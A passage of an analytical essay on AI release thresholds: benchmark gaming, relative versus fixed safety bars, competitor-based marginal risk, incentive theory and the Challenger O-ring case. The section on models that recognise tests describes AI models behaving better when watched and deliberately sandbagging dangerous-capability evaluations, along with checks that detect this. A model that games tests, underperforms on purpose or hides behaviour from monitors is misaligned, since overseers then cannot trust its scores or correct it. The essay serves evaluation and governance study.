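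Deliberate training toward a benchmark can still produce a real improvement, as Chen and colleagues showed. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce one kind of misbehaviour at a time. An agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and used the benchmark results to look for a better method. They measured how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, a rise from 60 to 80 closes half the gap.

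The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A held-out benchmark like this is the natural check on training toward a test. But it covers only failures that somebody already knows how to measure, so an untested kind of failure could get worse unnoticed.

The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. If agents can do this work cheaply, developers can put far more effort into raising benchmark scores, so they will need held-out tests more. Short tests will need particular care. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three fixed sets of 25 questions could recover the main differences between models on their eight benchmarks. Using fewer questions saves a great deal of money, but a developer who trained on those 75 could improve the results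 of the whole suite without making the model generally safer.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better because it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks and never breaks one when it recognises a test. Then:

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and fails 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers measure a failure rate of 8%. If its successor recognises 60% and is otherwise the same, they measure 4%. The measured failure rate has halved, but users still face the same 10% rate.

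Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. The company thinks they may do this more consistently than researchers believe. It also warns that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. The model would then get a falsely reassuring low danger score despite having those abilities.

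Outside reviewers share the concern. Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on the model's low measured rate of misaligned behaviour, but METR (2026) thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened that assessment. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. A post from Redwood Research argues that such assessments are less reliable than developers' system cards and risk reports suggest.

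A model that recognizes a test can look less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test understated how well they behaved. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. This suggests that a test can be useful for ranking models even when its absolute scores are wrong. But a ranking is little help with a fixed release threshold, which depends on the absolute score.

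In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a training rule that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set specific blocking thresholds for this, according to The Indian Express. The idea is sound, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model usually knows it is being tested. But the recognition rate can mislead too, because testers often detect recognition by reading a model's written reasoning. If training punished the model for mentioning tests, it might stop mentioning them but still recognise them. OpenAI's guidelines address a related danger by hiding that reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that models don't learn to evade people who monitor their reasoning.

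Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on real use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. For agents, another model imitates the software tools' responses, though mistakes in the imitation can reveal that it is a test.

Statistical checks can catch some cases after a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for models that failed easy questions while passing hard ones, which is unlikely even when the total score looks normal. They instructed models to be unusually cautious on selected questions, and the check caught at least 80% of these runs while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. A model that was equally cautious throughout would not show this pattern, so testers would have to compare its results with its earlier ones. The models in this experiment were also following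 the researchers' instructions, and a model that hid its behaviour without being told to might be harder to catch.

### Changes made by the people who keep score

A composite score can rise without any change to the model. If a model scores 90, 88, 86 and 60 on four tests, its average is 81. If the developer drops the last test, the average becomes 88. Changing the weights after seeing the results can have a similar effect.

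A developer can have good reasons to drop a test. Ryan reports that, after incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This made testing safer but left less evidence about what the models do online. If a developer averages the remaining tests, it should recalculate the old model's score from the same tests, because otherwise the two scores aren't comparable. It should also say which danger it no longer measures.

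Developers can also redefine the release threshold. Anthropic replaced its release policy in February 2026, and the commentator thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the new policy at any time, so it is only a plan and outsiders have to trust the company. Tests and dangers change, so rewriting a policy is not by itself evidence of bad faith, but it is suspicious when a model is about to miss the old threshold.

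A threshold is even easier to move when nobody has stated it as a number. Anthropic had expert teams work on biological tasks with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. The same critic, thezvi, agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, each model can be a little more capable than the last and still fall below the threshold.

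Selective reporting can raise a safety score without any change to the tests. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on two models that are equally safe. Because of noise, the newer model will do better on about ten of them, and a report that shows only those ten will make it look safer. There is little public evidence that AI developers hide bad safety results this way, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because they don't know which tests a company ran. A developer can remove the doubt by publishing its list of tests, weights and thresholds before testing, then reporting every result, including any from tests it abandoned, and explaining why it abandoned them.

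### Goodhart's law

Many of these problems are examples of Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Refusal rates are the simplest example. Among models that nobody has trained to refuse, one that refuses more dangerous requests is probably safer. Once developers train for refusals, a model can raise its score by refusing indiscriminately, so the rate becomes a weaker measure of safety. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten versions also makes the score less reliable, even though no model changes, because the choice partly selects for luck. A safety score that really measures capability has a different fault, since it would mislead people even if nobody were trying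 to raise it.

But the popular form is too strong. The automated researchers' gains carried over to other tests, and OpenAI's test scores still helped to predict behaviour in real use. A measure under pressure may lose only some of its value, and held-out tests can show roughly how much is left. If a model gains 10 points on tests its developer used during training and 4 on comparable held-out tests, 4 is the better estimate of the improvement.

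### Gaming a pass/fail test

A developer can raise a composite score by working on whichever test is easiest to improve, or by arguing over the weights. Neither method works when release depends on passing a single test.

A release threshold gives developers the most reason to raise a score when it is just below the threshold. If every point had the same value, a developer would gain as much by moving from 60 to 61 as from 79 to 80. With a threshold of 80, only the second move allows the company to release its product. A company whose model scores 79 therefore has a strong motive to rerun the test, reword a question or dispute a few marks. It would have no such motive at 60, where these small changes could not bring the score up to 80, or at 95, where the model has already passed.

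Economists have found this pattern in their own journals, where statistically significant results are easier to publish. Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016), in *Star Wars*, examined some 50,000 tests in leading journals and found too few results that narrowly missed significance and too many that narrowly reached it. The same check would be hard to run on AI releases, because few companies publish numerical thresholds for their safeguards.

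Repeating a test may be enough to get a model past the release threshold. Suppose a model's true score is 78, the threshold is 80, and each test uses 400 new requests. The model has about a one in six chance of passing a single test. If the developer may try ten times and keep the best result, the chance of passing is more than 80%. If testers instead combine all ten attempts into one result, the chance is about one in a thousand.

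Requiring the confidence bound to meet the threshold, as Lonkar proposes for critical errors, also helps. With 400 requests, a model would need to score about 83 to show with 95% confidence that its true score is at least 80. The model with a true score of 78 would have about a 5% chance of reaching 83 in ten attempts. Developers would still be under pressure to reach 83, but one who raised a result by a point to get there would be much less likely to release a model whose true score is below 80. Neither precaution works against a developer who has trained the model on the test questions, because the score is then wrong in every attempt.

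## Judging a new model by whether it is safer than the one it replaces

Suppose testers have correctly found that a new model is safer than the current one, but it still misses the release threshold. If the developer withholds it, people keep using the more dangerous model. This is the strongest argument for counting partial progress. It supports a relative criterion, a release rule that compares a system with its predecessor or with competitors' systems instead of with a fixed level.

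### The replacement argument

If people use a chatbot 30 million times a month and it gives a harmful answer in 3 of every 10,000 uses, it gives 9,000 harmful answers a month. A successor that does so in 2 of every 10,000 uses would give 6,000 if it took over all the old model's work. The number of harmful answers falls in proportion to the rate, with no sudden drop at any release threshold. If the developer's threshold is 1 in 10,000, each month it holds the successor back to try to reach that threshold therefore leads to 3,000 more harmful answers than a full replacement would.

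The argument assumes that the developer withdraws the old model, that people use the new one about as much and for similar purposes, and that the comparison covers all the harms that matter.

Developers often keep old models available, partly because other companies have built products on them. If the developer keeps the old chatbot available and the new one attracts 20 million uses a month from people who did not use the old one, the monthly total of harmful answers rises from 9,000 to 13,000. Attackers can choose whichever model is easier to misuse, so a safer model does not hinder them while the old one remains available. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw it.

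A comparison can also miss harms that only the new model can cause. If the old model only answered questions and the new one can also operate a computer, comparing their answers will not show how often the new model wrongly deletes files.

Comparing two models is often easier than measuring the risk of either. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well. European transport regulators use such a comparison, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for organisations that replace an existing process with AI, because the correct outcomes needed to score either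 one may be unknown or too expensive to collect. But they also note that people sometimes consider a long-standing system safe only by convention. A comparison with such a system shows which of the two is better, but both may be unsafe.

### Uses, failures and severity

The assumption about use matters because a better model usually attracts more of it. The total harm is:

harm = number of uses × failure rate × severity

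If severity is 1 for an average failure of the old chatbot, the example gives these results:

| Situation | Uses a month | Failures per 10,000 uses | Severity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 million | 3 | 1 | 9,000 |
| New model, same use | 30 million | 2 | 1 | 6,000 |
| New model, twice the use | 60 million | 2 | 1 | 12,000 |
| New model, twice the use and worse failures | 60 million | 2 | 1.5 | 18,000 |

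The new model fails a third less often, but if people use it twice as much, it causes a third more harm. Each failure may also do more damage if the new model is more capable. For example, an agent with access to a company's accounts can lose the company's money directly, while a chatbot can only give bad advice about it. If each failure is also 50% more harmful, the total harm is double that of the old model.

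Supporters of the replacement argument can reply that a developer can estimate these changes and account for them. In this example, the new model reduces harm as long as the product of use and severity grows by less than half. The developer knows how much use grew after earlier releases, and it can limit access. If severity stays the same, a cap of 45 million uses a month would keep harm from rising.

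The result also depends on where the extra use comes from. Suppose all 30 million extra uses come from a competitor's chatbot that fails as often as the old model. The two old chatbots together caused 18,000 harmful answers a month, and the new model causes 12,000, so total harm falls by a third. If the extra use comes from people who previously used no AI, total harm rises, though those people presumably get some benefit.

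This reply works well for common accidents, because the developer has records of use and of failures. It is weaker for severity, particularly when a model has abilities that no earlier model had. If an estimate of severity could be wrong by a factor of ten, a one-third fall in the failure rate is weak evidence about whether total harm will rise or fall.

### Why the old model is still in use

If the old model also fails the threshold, the developer has to explain why it is still available. There may be a good reason, such as the developer having raised the threshold or discovered a fault since the release. The old model may also be too weak to need the same safeguards. In that case, the new model could refuse dangerous requests more often and still be riskier, because the answers it did give would be more useful to an attacker.

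Besides releasing the new model or leaving things as they are, the developer could repair the old model, restrict it or switch it off. The replacement argument can obscure these options. Some improvements, such as a better content filter, may also work on the old model. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI will review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but this does not commit it to withdrawing the model.

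Withdrawing the old model also has drawbacks, since people lose a useful service and some may switch to a more dangerous one. If the developer has considered these drawbacks and still cannot fix the old model, releasing a safer replacement may be the best choice. But it should withdraw the old model at the same time, because continuing to sell it would undermine the argument that its dangers justify releasing the new one.

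In November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards, so its customers have to use earlier models in the meantime. The delay harms them only if GPT-6.1 Astra would be safer than those models in ordinary use, and a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

### Drift from one version to the next

Comparing a new model with its predecessor may be sound for one release but let safety decline over several. Suppose a developer releases a new model if its safety score is at most 2 points below its predecessor's, since a difference that small could be noise. If the first model scores 90 and each successor scores 2 points lower than the one before, every successor passes, but the fifth scores 80.

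A rule that allows no deterioration can have the same effect if testers have to prove that a model got worse. If they test each model on 1,000 dangerous requests, a real fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 88% would be statistically significant only about three times in ten. The developer can avoid this by requiring testers to prove instead that the new model is not worse by more than a stated margin.

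Medical researchers compare new treatments with existing ones in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Doctors may accept a small loss of effect if, for example, the new treatment is easier to take. But the slightly worse treatment may then become the standard for the next trial. Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* that the standard treatment can become less effective over several rounds of this, which researchers call biocreep.

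*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates biocreep with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. Normally, a treatment that is too weak has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. If a tenth of the patients switch to the other treatment during the trial, that chance can rise to 8–10%, because switching makes the two groups more alike. A shared content filter could hide a difference between two AI models in the same way. If the filter blocks most dangerous requests before they reach either model, the two will get similar scores even if one is less safe, and the difference will matter only once an attacker gets past the filter.

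A poor test also favours the new treatment. According to *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to these trials, a trial that cannot distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one may show no difference, making the new treatment look good enough. The same flaw would probably make a treatment fail a trial meant to show that it is better. Similarly, if both models resist every jailbreak in an outdated test, the new model will appear no worse than the old one, even if it is more vulnerable to newer jailbreaks. A relative criterion therefore gives a developer less reason to improve its tests.

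Biocreep is a risk with stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, and with artificial heart valves. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that trials comparing devices from different manufacturers often allowed the new device a rate of bad outcomes more than 1.5 times the old one's. If the rate rose by half in each generation, it would more than triple in three generations. The review also warns against accepting a less effective device in return for a theoretical benefit, since some expected benefits of new devices never appeared. A developer that accepts a small loss of safety in return for a more useful model should likewise check that the model is more useful.

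The losses a margin permits will not necessarily occur. If some versions are better than their predecessors and others worse, the changes partly cancel out. But the margin itself is weak protection. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered trials, supports this and notes that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and expense of very large trials. AI developers have the same incentive, because halving the margin requires about four times as many test cases.

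### Slow progress and a moving baseline

A relative criterion can also be too lenient when every version improves. Suppose each version cuts the failure rate by 10%, and the developer needs a hundredfold reduction. The number of versions, n, is:

0.9ⁿ = 0.01

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.9) ≈ 44

At four versions a year, this would take 11 years, and each version would pass a test of whether it was safer than the last. Total harm could still rise throughout. Four versions would cut the failure rate by about 34% in a year, but if use doubled in that year, total harm would grow by 31%.

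In medicine, the remedy for biocreep is to keep the original evidence in the comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on trials of migraine-prevention drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the trials that compared the older drug with a placebo. A developer can likewise compare each version with both the last one and a fixed reference. In the example where each version loses 2 points, a rule that no version may score below 88 would stop the decline after one release.

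Tests of dangerous abilities need a fixed reference too. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose 2% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the old technology, and four successive models raise this to 5%, 8%, 11% and 14%. Each model raises the success rate by only 3 percentage points over the previous one, but the fourth raises it by 12 points over the fixed baseline. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently state which kind of baseline they use.

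Some current documents name a year for the baseline. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 compares a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons to that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. A fixed year keeps a dangerous ability from looking harmless merely because the previous model had it too.

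### Comparison with competitors

A developer may also argue that its model adds little risk because a competitor already offers something equally dangerous. Marginal risk is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, and here the baseline is another company's product. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies referred to this kind of comparison, openly or by implication, in the safety policies they had in October 2025:

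| Company | Provision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. |
| OpenAI | The company could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones. |
| Google DeepMind | The company might lower its security if its model could do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. |
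| Meta | A model counted as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". |
| Microsoft | The company considered what its model added to existing tools, including models with published weights. |
| Amazon | The company asked whether its model gave material help beyond publicly available research and tools. |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. For that ordinary judgement, the framework does not require OpenAI to announce a change or remain more protective than the competitor.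 A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore influence a release without OpenAI formally using the clause.

If two models could each enable the same catastrophe, a literal reading of Meta's definition has the odd result that neither counts as critical, because neither is necessary for the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

The reasoning behind these clauses is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get complete instructions from one model, stronger safeguards on a second may not stop him. Safeguards also take time and money, and a company that spends more on them than its competitors may lose customers. Biosecurity researchers sometimes reason similarly about a virus that many laboratories already hold, although Williams and colleagues point out that these researchers work under strict regulation. The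 brief uses aviation as a contrary example, since a regulator would be unlikely to let a company weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### When one more model does add risk

To use such a clause properly, a company must show that the competitor's model has reached the threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model needed them, and it would know even less about a competitor's model. A company also cannot see all of a competitor's safeguards, and if it is under commercial pressure, it has a motive to underestimate them.

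Even with perfect information, a second poorly protected model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know that the first model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. Someone who already uses a famous chatbot may not know that an obscure one is more dangerous, or may lack the equipment to run a model from published weights. Attackers are also likely to gain from using both models, because one may be good at a step where the other fails.

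Accidents are different because they increase with the number of people exposed. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second company that weakens its safeguards exposes its own users to the same danger. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second model like it could double the probability, and two escaped models might also help each other.

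The marginal risk of each company can be small even when their combined risk is enormous. A commenter on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* illustrates this with invented figures for developers trying to build an AI far more capable than people. The results match a calculation in which each developer has an independent 80% chance of success, and success by anyone leads to catastrophe 90% of the time:

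| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of three developers can correctly claim that the other two would cause almost as much danger on their own. If all three act on that claim, the chance of catastrophe is 89%. The calculation treats the others' behaviour as fixed. As acknowledged in the discussion under the post, this leaves out possible coordination and the greater chance that someone defects when more developers are involved.

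Williams and colleagues expect these clauses to lower standards because competitors respond to each other. One careless company could set the level for the whole industry if the others weaken their safeguards to keep up. Standards could also erode gradually as each company accepts a small increase in risk that looks reasonable on its own. This resembles the drift between successive versions of one model, but no single company makes all the decisions. Stelling and colleagues also warned that comparisons with competitors could let companies weaken standards collectively.

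The law may not accept the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this excuse to the case of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at his mine, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. A company that recognised a danger and later weakened its safeguards would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

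### The case against acting alone

Defenders of these policies reply that a strict company may make matters worse by stopping alone. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It has since separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

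The policy also commits Anthropic to following its stricter industry-wide recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Comparison with competitors can therefore raise standards as well as lower them, but only if companies can check what the others do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that one company's example can raise standards too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that other companies become more interested in a responsible practice once job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the field. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that even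 its best practices are far from adequate.

The defenders' reply is a better argument against abandoning AI development than against withholding a particular model. A developer that withholds one model can still continue its research, sell its earlier models and argue for regulation. The reply also doesn't justify reducing a company's safeguards to a competitor's level, because a company can stay in business without being as careless as its worst rival.

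*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. This restraint is limited, and Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. If customers leave for less careful companies during the pause, that will support the defenders' argument. If most stay, or competitors also slow down, companies will find it harder to claim that they cannot afford to wait alone.

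## How fixed bars and graded credit change what developers work on

Whether a company waits for better safeguards depends partly on what it gains by improving them, so a release rule is an incentive as well as a test. The same engineers can work on different problems under a pass/fail rule than under a graded one, months before anyone decides on release.

### What each rule pays for

Suppose a model scores 70 for refusing dangerous requests and 60 for resisting expert attackers. Raising the refusal score by a point takes half a month of an engineer's time, and raising the resistance score by a point takes two months. The developer has 20 engineer-months before the release decision and spends them only on work that the rule rewards:

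| Release rule | How the developer spends the time | Refusals | Resistance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for every point on the average | 15 months on refusals, 5 on resistance | 100 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| Both scores must reach 70 | 20 months on resistance | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Both scores must reach 80 | None, because passing would take 45 months | 70 | 60 | 65 |

Graded credit raises the average most, but almost all the improvement is on the easy measure. With the bar at 70, the developer works only on the model's weakness and has no reason to continue to 75 once it reaches 70. The bar of 80 is out of reach for this release, so a small improvement earns no credit.

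A regulator could make graded credit favour the harder work by giving resistance more than four times the weight of refusals. But the regulator would have to know how much effort each improvement takes the developer, and that changes as techniques improve.

The last row of the table is too pessimistic for a developer that plans several releases, because safeguards built now may also protect the next model. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), reports that companies hire more safety and security staff once they tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. According to Painter, leaders who had seen this work as unrelated to their products realise that it could one day delay their most advanced models. METR helps companies write such policies, so Painter is not a neutral observer, but Anthropic has described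 the same effect. In a statement quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, it said that several teams had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of safeguards in time.

A distant bar motivates only developers who think they can reach it. Painter recalls someone at a company of about 30 people saying that meeting the security requirements might mean halting research and moving the whole team to security work. Such a company would probably benefit more from help with the first steps than from a bar it expects to miss.

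### When measured work crowds out the rest

Both kinds of rule reward only what the tests measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

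In their model, people are willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and don't mind how they divide it between tasks, so they follow the employer's wishes. A bonus for one task changes this, because an hour on that task now pays more than an hour on any other.

Imagine a safety team that works 100 hours a week. It spends m hours raising a refusal score and u hours looking for dangers that no test covers. Suppose the value of its work is √(m × u), which means that neither activity is worth anything without the other. On a fixed wage, the team divides its time equally, as its manager asks:

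√(50 × 50) = 50

A bonus for the refusal score persuades the team to work 120 hours, but it spends them all on refusals:

√(120 × 0) = 0

The team works longer and the score rises, but the work is now worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is better than any bonus in cases like this, where the unmeasured task is essential and the worker can freely move time between the tasks.

If the two tasks compete less directly, some reward may still be worthwhile. When the measure is exact, their formula for the best reward amounts to:

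best reward = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount displaced)

The best reward for an extra hour of measured work is the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If measured work is worth 10 an hour, unmeasured work is worth 8 an hour and each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best reward is 10 − 4 = 6. If unmeasured work is worth 25 an hour instead, the best reward is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, so any bonus does harm. If the measure is inexact and the worker dislikes risk, a positive reward should be closer to zero.

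The theory fits a pattern in the fast-food industry. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales to the parent company, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchisee also benefits from the restaurant's long-term value, which a manager with a sales bonus might neglect. The pattern alone doesn't rule out other explanations.

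A release can be worth far more to a developer than any bonus is to a worker, so it may draw much effort towards the tests. Under graded credit, that effort continues until the score reaches its maximum, whereas under a pass/fail rule it stops once the model passes, and staff are free to look for dangers that nobody has measured. The developer's lack of interest in raising a passing score from 80 to 90 is then an advantage, though the company may just as easily move those staff to product features.

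Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can protect unmeasured work by restricting the activities that compete with it, instead of rewarding the work itself. A release rule could similarly reserve a fixed number of hours for red-teamers to search for new failures, whatever they find. The employer can also put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer might judge one team by its test scores and have another look for unknown dangers without a target.

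### Schools with pass-rate targets

Pass marks can lead teachers to neglect pupils as well as subjects. Suppose the pass mark is 60, ten pupils score 58 and ten score 40. A teacher has 20 spare hours, and each hour raises one pupil's score by a point. The teacher can bring all ten stronger pupils up to the mark, or just one of the weaker ones. If officials judge the school by how many pupils pass, the teacher has a strong reason to ignore the weaker group.

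*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) looked for this effect in Chicago's public schools after two reforms, the school district's own targets in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. Both pressed schools to get more pupils over a set standard. The study compared pupils tested under each reform with similar pupils tested before it. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.

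The standard was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, so the researchers could also check whether the gains depended on where it was set. Their results suggest that teachers gave more attention to pupils near the current standard. This is better evidence of an incentive effect than the gains alone, which might have come from better teaching overall. Research on similar targets elsewhere has had mixed results, partly because the schools and tests differed.

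Whether AI developers would have the same incentive as Chicago's schools depends on how the release rule combines its tests. The schools gained by increasing the number of pupils who passed, so they could neglect some pupils and still improve their results. A developer judged by how many tests its model passes could likewise work on the near misses and ignore the test where the model does worst. The soft score described earlier, the share of conditions met, would encourage this if it decided releases. But if the model must pass every test, the developer cannot release it until it passes that one too.

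Regulators may learn more from the study about how companies differ. A single bar for the whole industry would most encourage companies just below it, and would do little to encourage careless companies far below it or careful ones already above it. Pupils move on at the end of the year, but a developer can keep improving the same safeguards, so companies far below the bar may have more reason to persist than Chicago's teachers had with their weakest pupils.

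### A bar as an early commitment

The best argument for a fixed bar is that people set it before they know which model it will stop. The Carnegie Endowment primer argues that, at that point, even people who disagree about the dangers of AI can accept the same rule. The rule protects those who expect dangerous capabilities soon, while those who expect them much later or not at all think it will require little beyond the testing.

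Agreement is harder just before a launch. The company knows roughly what a delay would cost, but not whether it would prevent any harm. The people deciding may have spent months on the model and promised it to customers. If the rule lets them weigh partial progress, they can sincerely conclude that a small shortfall doesn't matter. A fixed bar leaves less room for this reasoning because they only have to check whether the model passed.

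In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe thresholds for intolerable risk as one of the only ways companies may be willing to refuse a release. They cite Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early warning threshold for hacking. Google also said that a revised version might reach the critical level within months, and that the company had sped up its work on safeguards. The threshold thus prompted this work before the model reached the critical level, and outsiders could see the reason for it.

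Newman and colleagues propose that governments, academics and civil society groups help set and monitor these thresholds, because companies have an interest in releasing their models. They point to food and medicines, where independent institutions decide how much risk is tolerable.

Someone also needs to check whether a developer meets a published bar. Painter warns that detailed test results are of little use unless outside experts examine whether they support the company's claims. He also sees a tendency to present tests as an exploration of a model's abilities, even though the policy requires evidence that the model stays below a threshold.

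### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch these rings. When tests and flights showed damage to the rings, both increased the amount they considered acceptable.

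NASA engineers had objected years earlier, calling Thiokol's position on the joint design "completely unacceptable" in a January 1979 memo. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned away 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) of a ring, but nobody reported this at the top-level review for the next flight. After a backup ring also showed damage in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. According to the Presidential Commission, the project manager who imposed such constraints also regularly waived them.

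The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains this as a case of the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the concept as a process by which departures from norms, such as safety protocols, become ingrained in an organisation. Vaughan found that the engineers misread the damage in three ways:

- After a flight with damage, the next might have less or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem.
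- When the damage was unusually bad, the circumstances seemed so exceptional that they did not expect it to happen again.
- When damage became frequent, they took the repeated pattern as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

The flights with less damage are the closest parallel to partial credit. The damage had decreased, but the engineers had not shown that the joint was safe. Each safe return also made the next decision to fly easier. In Vaughan's account, the people involved did not hide the problem. They followed every procedure, and this convinced them that they had done all they could.

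Before the final launch, engineers warned about the low temperatures but lacked the data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine. In effect, those who wanted to stop the launch had to prove that it was dangerous. A fixed bar puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, so missing data counts against a launch.

But NASA already had standards and a formal review meant to challenge engineers' risk assessments. Vaughan writes that the review approved the flights because its members depended on the project teams for information and analysis. The case therefore supports a fixed bar only if someone independent can check the evidence and the person responsible for the schedule cannot waive the bar. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not clearly separate these roles.

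The Presidential Commission recommended an independent safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after years of accepting damage from foam. Vaughan considers the organisational causes of the two accidents remarkably similar.

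An AI developer could drift in the same way if it releases several models that narrowly miss a bar and sees no disaster. It may have even less reason for confidence than NASA, whose engineers could examine the rings after a flight. A developer may never learn that someone misused its model, particularly if it has published the weights.

### When the bar is wrong or the company moves it

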